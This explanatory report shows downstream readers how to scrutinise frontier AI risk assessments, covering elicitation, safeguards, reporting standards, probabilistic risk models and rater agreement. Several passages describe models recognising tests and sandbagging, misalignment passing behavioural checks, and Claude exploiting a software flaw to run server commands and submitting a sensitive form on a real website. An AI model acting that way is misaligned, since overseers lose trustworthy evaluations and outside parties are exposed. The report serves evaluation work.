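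The models have changed a great deal since then. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 concerns a model more than a year newer than most of those in the trial. Anyone who cites the trial against that judgement assumes that the newer model helps beginners no more than the old ones did. Only another trial could settle that, and its models would probably also be out of date by the time it finished.

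### Tests that miss what a model can do

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what frontier systems can do depends on the context, the prompts and the tools connected to them. Testers therefore work on "elicitation", which means finding the prompts, tools and working time that get the best performance from a model.

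Even good elicitation can miss some of what a model can do, so OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound. A reader should examine elicitation most closely when the conclusion is reassuring, and check whether the testers tried several approaches, gave the model the tools an attacker would have, and reported how the score changed with more computing time.

Refusals create a similar problem. A model that declines to answer dangerous questions gets a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge, even if it knows the answers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that a developer who reports only results with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypassed them. An assessment of misuse usually needs results both with and without safeguards.

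Models can also recognise that they are being tested. They might then behave better than in ordinary use, or deliberately perform worse to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help if the model recognises those too. In the August risk report, Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that this awareness may be more common, and its models' covert capabilities stronger, than it believes.

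One of the report's main claims is that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that runs through all their behaviour. Anthropic offers four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these particular models, and tests of their behaviour. Two of them support only "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. However, the same weakness might undermine two of them, because a misaligned model that recognises tests could pass the behavioural tests, and earlier models could have earned their good record in the same way.

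Cotra raises a related doubt about the alignment benchmarks that companies report, because outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Evidence from real use is less open to this problem. For example, when OpenAI replays records from its coding assistant to see how a new model behaves, the model has fewer clues that it is being tested than it would in an invented scenario.

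### When the tested version differs from the one in use

Just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and Anthropic disagreed over whether a test of Claude had examined the version that voters use. The nonprofit had commissioned a study that tested seven AI products with common Google searches about candidates and voting. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, the worst rate that Gardner gave for any product.

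McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to a summary of that story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson objected that the testers had done part of the work through an API (the interface developers use to connect a model to their own programs), where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web, and had found them comparable.

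Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because its web product has default instructions that the company can adjust without changing the model. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes election safeguards that include directing people to accurate voting information. The organisers of an earlier test, with about 50 experts and five models, had already acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites.

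Still, Anthropic said only that safeguards "may" have been off, while the testers had made a comparison. The testers' evidence is therefore somewhat stronger, although the comparison was internal and "comparable" doesn't specify how many questions they used or how close the answers were. The testers could settle most of the dispute by publishing pairs of answers to the same questions from the same day. Anthropic could also run the October questions through its website and publish the error rate.

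The right version to test depends on who is relying on the result. API results are indirect evidence for a voter who uses Claude's website. They are probably better evidence than website results for a newspaper that wants to build a voter guide on Claude, because the newspaper would connect through the API and might not get the website's safeguards. The same goes for the laboratory software firm.

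Even an undisputed error rate would not be enough to estimate how many people missed a vote. Anthropic found in a one-week sample that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app were specifically about elections or voting. The estimate would also require knowing how many of those people asked about voting logistics, believed a wrong answer and didn't check it elsewhere.

Versions can also differ by design. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial research can apply to use Mythos. A test of what Mythos knows about viruses therefore also applies to Fable, but a test of how often Fable refuses does not apply to Mythos. A biomedical company that gets access to Mythos would need its own controls on who may use it and for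 what, because it can't rely on the safeguards that justified releasing Fable to everyone.

### The details a reader needs

Readers can spot most of these problems only if the assessors report how they ran their tests. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It consists of 28 questions about a developer's report, in six groups: the threat, the construction of the test, the elicitation, the model's results, the human results for comparison, and the interpretation. The table lists the questions most useful to a downstream user and explains why each detail matters.

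| Detail to look for | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous capability | Otherwise the developer can describe almost any score as reassuring |
| A sample question and answer | It lets a specialist judge whether the test resembles the real task |
| The exact model version and the safeguards active during the test | The results may describe a different product from the one in use |
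| The prompts, tools and other elicitation | A low score may reflect weak testing |
| The number of runs and the uncertainty in the score | Repeated runs of the same test can give different scores |
| Who the human comparison group were and how they performed | "Better than humans" could mean better than first-year students |
| What finding would reverse the conclusion, and whether the developer registered it in advance | It is easy to explain away a bad result after seeing it |
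| Notable disagreements about what the results mean | A single conclusion can hide a divided team |
| The time allowed for interpreting results before release | A rushed team is more likely to miss a problem |

Omitting a small detail about a test can mislead readers. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version of ProtocolQA, a published test about laboratory procedures, that replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but it also made the score not directly comparable with scores on the original test. A reader who didn't know about the change might mistake a lower score for evidence of a weaker model.

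McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer could answer all 28 questions fully about a test that measures the wrong thing. A developer could also report excellent tests badly, but an outside reader would then have no way to know that they were excellent. The standard covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, although most of the questions would suit a cybersecurity test just as well. An adopter can send the relevant questions to a supplier and assume the less favourable possibility wherever the supplier doesn't answer. For instance, if the supplier won't name the version it tested, the adopter should treat the results as applying to a different version from the one it is adopting.

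### Should evaluators publish their evidence?

Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, considers the broad claims about losing control of AI too vague to verify, and better reporting of individual tests would not change that. An auditor can check a claim that a monitor caught 380 of 400 planted attempts at sabotage, but not a claim that the risk of losing control is "low".

Cotra concludes that outside evaluators should spend less effort verifying companies' claims and more producing their own evidence, much as scientists investigate an open problem. They should also publish as much of that evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of the difficult scientific judgements.

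Cotra expects more detailed publication to help competing companies adopt one another's safety methods. Legal and social barriers make it hard for them to share these methods privately, so they learn about them mainly from public documents, which rarely give enough detail to copy the methods. Publication would also bring in scientists outside the companies, who stand to gain much less than company staff from faster AI development. And it would let outsiders judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

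The argument is persuasive for claims about losing control, where the methods are unsettled and much depends on judgement, but it is weaker for plain matters of fact. An auditor with the right access could have checked whether contractors' conversations with Claude passed through the bioweapon filters, and might have found the gap months earlier. Publication also helps most downstream users only indirectly. A hospital manager will not read an appendix on monitoring methods, so she benefits only if someone competent reads it and publicly objects to its mistakes.

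There are good reasons to withhold some evidence, such as security. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so it gave less detail about each case. Readers can judge Claude's behaviour reasonably well without the names, but they mostly cannot check Anthropic's claim that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

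Developers may also leave out details of a weapons test because they could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give these details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, instead of publishing them, and print a statement from that party in the public report. Several developers already share many details with such bodies, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The statement is most useful if it specifies what the third party checked, since "we have reviewed the evaluation" could describe anything from an afternoon's reading to a week of work.

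Trade secrets are harder to assess from outside, because a company has commercial reasons to call a detail secret and readers can't see what they are missing. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to negotiate redactions to protect intellectual property, and that they lack the capacity to publish everything. For its report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can still interpret the findings about as well as Cotra can. That may be true of the reasoning, but another team would need the prompts and code to repeat the analysis exactly.

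## Checking how the risk numbers were produced

To turn test results into a probability of harm, assessors choose which accidents to consider, estimate how likely each step is and combine the estimates. Any of these choices can change the result by a factor of ten. If the assessors show this work, readers can check much of it without the developer's prompts and code. Two groups have published methods that lay it out in unusual detail. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI in a method called PRA for AI, and SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, produced a set of cyberattack models.

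### Rating scenarios in bands

In PRA for AI, assessors first list a system's "aspects": its capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each aspect, they ask what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same. The laboratory software firm might ask what Claude could do with full write access to the student database but no more capability than it has today.

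The assessors turn each worrying answer into a scenario with a starting event, intermediate steps and a final harm. They build some scenarios forwards from the system and others backwards from a harm, which can reveal routes that the forward approach missed. They have to consider harm from things the system does well, such as planning an intrusion, as well as from its mistakes.

Assessors grade severity by comparing the harm with a reference table that describes six levels in terms such as deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. They grade likelihood by estimating the probability of each step leading to the harm. In a simple case, they multiply the probability that the dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes the harm. The product falls into one of nine likelihood bands, and a fixed table converts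 severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9.

Seven of the bands cover odds from 1:10 to 1:1 trillion, a range of eleven factors of ten, so some must span more than a factor of ten. Two systems in the same band could therefore differ more in risk than two systems in neighbouring bands.

For each scenario, the assessors log their assumptions, the quality of the evidence, known biases, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. Readers can use this log to catch mistakes that they could not notice from the final risk level alone. For example, Wisakanto and colleagues describe an assessor who learns that testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts and uses this as partial evidence for one step of a misuse scenario. If the log shows that the assessor entered 30% for an attacker who can try ten times, the estimate is too low. With ten independent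 attempts, the attacker has a 97% chance of getting through at least once.

When a team does the assessment, its members first make their estimates separately. If these are far apart, the members compare their reasoning and may revise their estimates, but they don't have to agree. The team then keeps the highest remaining estimate, to avoid understating the risk.

Keeping the highest estimate tends to overstate the risk. Suppose each assessor is equally likely to choose the right band, the one below it or the one above it. A single assessor would overrate the risk a third of the time. Three independent assessors using this rule would overrate it 70% of the time and underrate it only 4% of the time. Discussion should reduce this bias, and for a possible catastrophe it may be right to err on the high side. But a large team will still tend to report a higher risk than a small one for the same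 system, so anyone comparing two assessments needs to know how many people made each.

The method also takes the highest level when it summarises several scenarios, so an assessment can understate the total risk even when it overstates every scenario. For example, ten separate scenarios with the same severity, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, have a combined probability of about 1 in 100, but the summary shows only the level for 1 in 1,000. The assessors also publish a grid that counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so a reader can roughly add up the probabilities.

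Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately favour breadth over depth, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is a good way to find risks that nobody had thought about. It is less helpful for deciding whether a risk is above or below a threshold, because a mediocre answer may be a range that includes the threshold.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

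Suppose an assessor uses the three-part multiplication above and can give only a range for each part. The probability that the model has the dangerous capability is between 0.1 and 1. If it does, the probability that someone misuses it this year is between 0.01 and 0.1, and so is the probability that the misuse causes the harm. Multiplying the three lowest values gives 1 in 100,000, and multiplying the three highest gives 1 in 100.

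A range spanning a factor of 1,000 reflects the uncertainty but is not much use, so assessors often calculate which part of the range is most plausible. This requires them to assume how likely each value is. A common choice is a log-uniform distribution, which treats every doubling within the range as equally likely, so that a value between 0.01 and 0.02 is as likely as one between 0.05 and 0.1. They also need to assume how the errors in the three estimates are related.

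If the errors in the three estimates are independent, an estimate that is too high will often offset one that is too low. The central 90% of the results then runs from about 5 in 100,000 to 2 in 1,000, a factor of 46. If all three estimates err in the same direction and to the same degree, the errors don't offset each other, and the central 90% runs from about 1.4 in 100,000 to 7 in 1,000, a factor of 500.

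| | Independent errors | Errors that move together |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Central 90% | 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 470 | 1 in 71,000 to 1 in 140 |
| Mean | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 690 |
| Chance that the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 33% |
| Chance that the risk exceeds 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 10% |

Both columns use the same evidence. The range in the first is narrower only because the assessor assumed that the errors were independent. If the risk threshold is 1 in 200, that assumption reduces the estimated chance that the risk exceeds the threshold from 10% to 0.5%.

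The assumption that errors in the estimates for different steps are independent is often doubtful, because the same people usually estimate all the steps, with the same test results and the same blind spots. If their testers didn't give the model good tools, they will probably underestimate both its capability and the chance that an attacker succeeds with it.

Conditional probabilities account for dependence between events, such as misuse being more likely when the capability exists, but they do not correct errors that the estimates share. An assessor can condition every step correctly on the one before and still set every number too low for the same reason.

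Splitting the scenario into more steps makes the independence assumption matter more. With six steps, each uncertain by a factor of ten, the central 90% of the overall estimate spans a factor of about 200 if the errors are independent and about 250,000 if they are perfectly correlated. The right width will usually be somewhere in between. An assessor can calculate both ranges in a few minutes, and a reader who gets only the narrow one should ask for the wide one.

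### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general approach of SaferAI's researchers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

The researchers defined a scenario by its attacker, target and method. Their example categories allow 560 combinations, from which they chose nine, mainly for being common, realistic and likely to become worse with AI. This leaves out attacks that AI might make possible for the first time. The researchers think such attacks are probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months, and they don't claim to cover them.

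Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups that each make 50 attempts a year, with a 2% success rate and $200,000 of damage per success, cause $20 million of damage a year. If AI increases the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 50%, the success rate to 3% and the damage per success by 10%, the yearly total almost triples to about $59 million, even though no single factor grew by more than half.

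The researchers split the probability of success further, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do at each stage of an intrusion. The attacker might have to get into the network, gain administrator rights, move to other machines and encrypt the files. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the researchers ask experts for the probability of each step given success in the previous one, then multiply these probabilities. The result is exact only if success at one step means the attacker has already succeeded at all the earlier ones. That is plausible for a simple break-in, but real attackers may repeat steps or take them in a different order.

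The next task is to estimate a baseline, the damage attackers would do without useful help from AI. The researchers drew on incident reports, police and government data, and security companies' figures, and an expert reviewed each model. The data are poor because attackers rarely describe their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. An error in the baseline carries through to any dollar estimate, even if the estimated effect of AI is right.

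To test whether review catches errors, the researchers gave one reviewer twelve probabilities. They had falsified three of the probabilities and the reasoning behind them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%. The test also involved only one reviewer and provides little evidence about errors less obvious than the planted ones.

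To connect the models to AI, the researchers used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each as indicators of what an AI system can do. Cybench consists of hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and selected five from each benchmark. An expert might have to estimate how likely a criminal group would be to gain administrator rights with an AI system that could solve every task up to the third one. Several of the attacks depend on deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests, so the experts had to extrapolate from hacking skill for those steps.

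The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts worked on one scenario, in which a moderately skilled criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware. The scenario had ten factors to estimate at each of five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's percentage confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop led by people with strong forecasting records, and made a second round of estimates.

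This one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. A company that trains frontier models can easily afford the money, but the time is a bigger obstacle, because nine scenarios done one after another would take well over a year and the models would change several times during that period. Experts who know both AI and cyberattacks are also scarce, as the 34 who did not take part suggest.

Finally, the researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times to build a distribution of yearly damage. In each round it draws all the values from the same expert, so that errors one person makes across several steps stay together. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps a 20% chance of success and another gives each 60%. Their estimates for all three steps succeeding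 are 0.8% and 21.6%, which average 11.2%. If the computer mixed their answers step by step, the average would be 6.4%, and most rounds would represent a view that neither expert holds.

Drawing from one expert at a time therefore avoids part of the problem in the three-step example. It doesn't address errors that all nine experts share, or correlated errors within one expert's stated ranges. The researchers also left out some links between factors. For instance, more criminals would probably try an attack if its success rate rose, but the model does not connect the two.

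### Estimates from people and language models

The experts' answers contain some warning signs. One expert's estimate of a factor was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1.

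When experts disagree about a quantity, a single estimate can greatly change the mean. If eight experts expect $10 million of damage and the ninth expects $1 billion, the mean is $120 million, though the median is still $10 million. Similarly, in the ransomware model, the mean of the experts' combined distribution was above its 75th percentile. The high estimate shouldn't be discarded, because the ninth expert may be the only one who is right. But a reader who gets only the mean should ask how many experts it depends on.

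For the other eight scenarios, the researchers got their estimates by prompting a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts. Panels of language models are cheap and might make estimates easier to reproduce. To test whether they can replace people, Murray and colleagues also ran the panel on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were lower than the human ones, often by up to 70%.

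These differences multiply, so if a panel's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each 55% too low, the total is about eleven times too low. In the ransomware scenario, the people's estimate of how much AI increases the risk was sometimes more than ten times the panel's. Nobody knows which was closer to the truth, because no one has compared either with actual attacks. The comparison is therefore evidence of agreement on probabilities, but it doesn't show that the totals for the other eight scenarios are close to what people would have estimated.

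The panel's estimates also led the models to predict, oddly, that current AI reduces the expected damage in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason was the panel's view that AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers. The other was a statistical side effect of the panel's ranges, which tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's and so removed the rare, very large losses that had raised the baseline's mean.

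SaferAI's researchers describe quantities with a distribution whose mean is the sum of the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, divided by six. In an invented example, the baseline damage from an attack runs from $1 million to $21 million and is most likely $2 million, so the mean is $5 million. The panel then decides that AI raises the most likely damage to $3 million, but gives a range of only $2 million to $4 million. The mean falls to $3 million, which implies that AI makes attacks less harmful even though the panel thinks it makes a typical attack worse.

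Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage, but they think the models can already help with relative questions, such as which defences to improve first. This is reasonable when errors affect everything in the comparison equally. Here they often don't, because the panel seems to understate quantities more than probabilities. A company that used the models to choose between preventing break-ins and limiting the damage from them might therefore be misled.

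The figures are also old. The models' "state of the art" setting reflects AI systems as of October 2025, when the best result on BountyBench was 12.5%. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity almost a year later. The models include a second setting for an AI system that can solve everything in both benchmarks, but the experts had never seen such a system when they estimated its effects.

Other omissions bias the results in different directions. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, which leaves out the effect of safeguards, and that defenders do not improve in response. Both assumptions tend to overstate the damage. The researchers also expect their method to underestimate risks where rare, extreme losses make up much of the total. These errors might partly cancel, but nobody has shown that they do.

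### Confidence arithmetic in safety cases

A safety case also divides a judgement into parts, but the parts are claims, and each has a number for how confident someone is that it is true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The conclusion of this part is that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It depends on three claims: monitoring will detect the attack within one day, staff will update the safety case within five days, and the system will go offline within one more. Four assumptions link the evidence to the claims and the claims to the conclusion, so seven components have to hold.

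For illustration, Barrett and colleagues set their confidence in the three claims, given the evidence, at 60%, 90% and 80%. They multiplied these by their confidence in the linking assumptions and got 20% for the whole argument. A more cautious method is to add up the doubts. The three claims contribute 40, 10 and 20 percentage points, and the linking assumptions bring the total above 100, so this method gives no confidence in the conclusion.

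They then calculated how sure a developer would have to be of each component to reach 95% confidence overall. The total doubt can be at most 5%, and a seventh of that is about 0.7%, so each component needs 99.3%. Multiplying the seven confidence levels together, instead of adding the doubts, gives almost the same figure. These seven components are only a small part of a full safety case, and with fifty components, each would need 99.9%. Barrett and colleagues expect such levels to be very hard to reach, particularly for claims about the future, such as how quickly staff will respond to an attack nobody has seen before.

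As in the three-step example, overall confidence depends on how the components are related. Multiplying the confidence in each component assumes that they are independent. Adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100% gives a minimum that holds however the components are related, although Barrett and colleagues list independence among this method's assumptions. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the seven components, the overall confidence is at least 65%. It is 70% if the components are independent and 95% if they would all fail together, for instance because the same overstretched team is responsible for all of them.

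Shared causes of failure help in this case because the argument breaks if any one part fails, so it is better for the failures to coincide. They hurt when one safeguard is meant to back up another. If two safeguards each have a 90% chance of stopping an attack, the chance that at least one works is 99% if they fail independently, but only 90% if every attack that defeats one also defeats the other. A reader should therefore check whether an argument needs all its parts or only one before deciding whether a shared weakness raises or lowers the estimated risk.

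This arithmetic also gives a developer who states an assumption a worse score than one who leaves it unstated, because every extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the total. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues applied, let assessors adjust the figures by hand to compensate. The adjustment may be sensible, but it makes safety cases harder to compare. Bloomfield and Rushby advise using such figures mainly for less critical systems. Their advice seems right for frontier AI, where the estimates can still help a developer find the weakest claim in an argument even if the overall percentage means little.

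Weaker claims can be made with more confidence. For example, "the chance of more than $1 billion in damage is below 1%" is easier to support than "there is no risk". Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty partly affects their own method, but believe that ranges and Monte Carlo simulation still let them make claims with high confidence. They can do this if the claim is weak enough to hold across most of the range. But the simulation only calculates what the experts' estimates imply, so it cannot make those estimates, or the model that connects them, more reliable.

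### Asking for the parts or the total

A critic of SaferAI's approach has suggested a simpler method, which is to tell experts everything a new AI model can do and ask them directly how much damage it will cause in a year. The critic thinks this would probably give more accurate answers, because experts can account for things that a fixed risk model leaves out. If an attack becomes very profitable, the number of attempts might rise sharply. If companies lose too much money, they will spend more on defence, and a government might intervene. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software. Any of these could change the total more than a better estimate of one step would.

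SaferAI's researchers reply that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to think about. Two experts asked for a total may be imagining different attacks without realising it. With narrow questions, the researchers can make sure that everyone has the same attack in mind, then see which step the experts disagree about. The researchers also want to know where the risk comes from, and a defender can't tell from a total whether to spend money on preventing break-ins or on faster recovery.

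The critic does not accept that easier agreement is an advantage. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and using one model chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. The objection is strong when the experts have the same attack in mind. When they don't, the researchers have a point, because some of the disagreement about the total comes only from a vague question.

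Each side accepts part of the other's case. The critic supports asking experts to explain their totals, with rough calculations if they like, because this makes the totals easier to check. SaferAI's researchers cite three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which more detailed questions led to better estimates, but admit that the findings may not apply to their kind of model. They are also unsure whether the benefits of asking narrow questions outweigh the losses from combining the answers. Murray and colleagues write in the methodology paper that splitting a step into specific routes will inevitably miss some real possibilities that an expert might have allowed for in a broader estimate.

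An experiment could settle which method is more accurate, at least for common kinds of attack. The organisers would randomly divide a large group of experts in two and give everyone the same information about the latest AI models. They would ask about outcomes that someone will later count, such as how many ransomware claims a group of insurers receives from small companies next year. One half would estimate each total directly. The other half would estimate the steps, and the organisers would use a model they had published beforehand to combine those estimates into totals.

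The experts in the second half should then see the model's total and say what they think it should be. If their revised totals were more accurate than the model's, the narrow questions would have been useful and the problem would be how the model combines the answers. If the direct estimates were more accurate than both, the critic would be right that the narrow questions add little to accuracy.

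The experiment would need dozens of outcomes in different industries and countries, ideally over several years, because one large attack could make either method look good by luck. The organisers would need to score whole ranges as well as best guesses, so that an expert who gave a narrow range and missed would do worse than one who admitted being unsure. They would also need to ask about total damage rather than the part caused by AI, since nobody can observe the same year without AI.

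SaferAI's researchers say they would like to check the two approaches against each other, but have lacked the time and the money to pay experts. A smaller version would take almost no extra time or money: the organisers could ask each expert for a total before starting on the steps, then afterwards show them the total implied by their estimates for the steps. If an expert first said $50 million and their step estimates imply $2 billion, they have either learned something from the exercise or found something missing from the model, and should be able to explain which.

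## Testing whether another team would reach the same result

If an expert's estimates for the individual steps imply a total forty times their direct estimate of it, the expert can tell that something is wrong. But estimates can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. A second team that assesses the same system from the start may catch mistakes that the first team couldn't see in its own work.

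The second team might reproduce a test score, a rating such as "high", a probability, or the decision that follows from them. Agreement on one doesn't guarantee agreement on another. Two teams could give probabilities that differ by a factor of thirty and both still recommend releasing the model with the same safeguards.

| Result | How to check it | What counts as agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | A second team tests the same model version with its own set-up and, if possible, its own tasks | The scores differ by no more than chance would explain |
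| Rating | Two or more people separately rate the same cases, which cover the whole scale | They agree clearly more often than chance would produce |
| Probability | Separate teams start from the same description of the system and compare their results at every stage | The highest and lowest estimates are close enough for the purpose |
| Decision | Someone applies the same decision rule to each team's result | The action is the same |

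### Test scores

The tasks in a test are only a sample of the ones the testers could have set, so a model's score has a standard error. This is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number of tasks. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, from about 50% to 70%.

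A second team that wrote its own 100 tasks of the same kind could easily get 52% or 68% even if neither team made a mistake. The two scores would have to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, or by about 7 points if each team used 400 tasks. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks are 20 versions each of five problems, a model that solves one problem will pass most of its versions, and the true interval is much wider.

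If both teams use the same tasks, any difference between their results comes from the set-up, such as the prompts and tools, or from the model's variation between runs, not from which tasks they happened to choose. The teams are then more likely to agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the result is right, because any flaw in the tasks affects both.

Because a model's answers can vary between runs, its score can depend heavily on how a team counts repeated tries. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question in a test correctly, and its tries are independent. A team that asks each question once will report a score of about 90%. A team that asks each question five times and counts only those the model gets right every time will report about 59% (0.9⁵). If the second team instead counts every question the model gets right at least once, it will report almost 100%.

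Two teams that report 90% and 59% for the same model may therefore not disagree. A hospital that wants a model to read each patient's test results once needs the 90% figure. Someone estimating how much a model could help an attacker usually needs the figure near 100%, because an attacker can ask again.

### Ratings

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is the share of cases on which they give the same rating. This can be misleading when most cases fall into one category. Suppose two raters each rate 90 of 100 systems "high" and 10 "low". If they assigned those ratings at random, they would agree 82% of the time on average, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Agreement of 84% would therefore be barely better than chance.

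Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the two assessors, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If they had each rated half the systems "high" and half "low", chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

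Two sets of ratings can match often and still have a low kappa. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026), Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 57 treatment plans for fictional rheumatology patients twice, with the same settings. One rating was the risk level, meaning how serious the harm would be if the plan were wrong and someone followed it. The two runs gave the same risk level for 88% of the plans, but the weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.16. The model had rated 52 of the 57 plans "high". Its ratings of how well the plans followed medical guidelines were more spread out, and those matched 84% of the time with a kappa of 0.79.

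Neither the 0.16 nor the 88% shows whether the risk ratings are reliable. The experiment included so few medium- and low-risk plans that it could hardly test whether the model can tell the levels apart, and Tempest-Walters attributes the low 0.16 to this imbalance. A proper test would need a set of cases that covers the whole scale. One model also rated everything, so the experiment measured repeatability and didn't test whether a different rater would agree.

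Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, compared the scores of two people who separately rated 15 security controls, such as access control and vulnerability scanning, in each of two open-source programs for running AI models. They used a scale from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong) and could consult only a fixed list of files. They gave the same score in 60% of the 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. Kappa was 0.41 when every disagreement counted equally, 0.58 when a two-level disagreement counted twice as much as a one-level one, and 0.73 when it counted four times as much. All three values come from the same 30 pairs of scores, so a reader who sees only "kappa = 0.73" should ask how disagreements were weighted.

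These disagreements may affect the final results more than Huang and colleagues expect. They think the effect is likely to be small because nearly all the disagreements are within one level. But in seven of the 12, one assessor gave a control 0 and the other gave it 1 or 2, so they disagreed about whether there was any usable evidence of the control. Under the framework's rules, an attack is placed at the highest level of feasibility if even one essential protection is absent. A one-level difference between 0 and 1 can therefore matter more than one between 2 and 3.

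Raters agreed much more closely in *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting AI agents pay for things. Eight people from universities and industry assessed 25 security threats between them. All eight assessed the same five threats, and each half of the group assessed a different ten of the remaining 20. They answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated its severity band from the answers. Pairs of raters' answers produced the same band 92.3% of the time. Gwet's AC2, which is less affected than kappa when most ratings fall in a few categories, was 0.984. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement, was 0.802, with a 95% interval from 0.520 to 0.978.

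This is good evidence that narrow questions and a fixed formula can produce consistent bands. But the questionnaire had already specified each threat and the kind of system it applied to, which leaves separate teams much less to disagree about. When Aviv and colleagues gave an automated threat-modelling tool a description of the same protocol, its output fully or partly covered only 32 of their 48 threats. Two outside annotators judged the other 16 valid and distinct. A team relying on the tool would have left those 16 unrated, even with a reliable rating method.

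### Disagreements of principle

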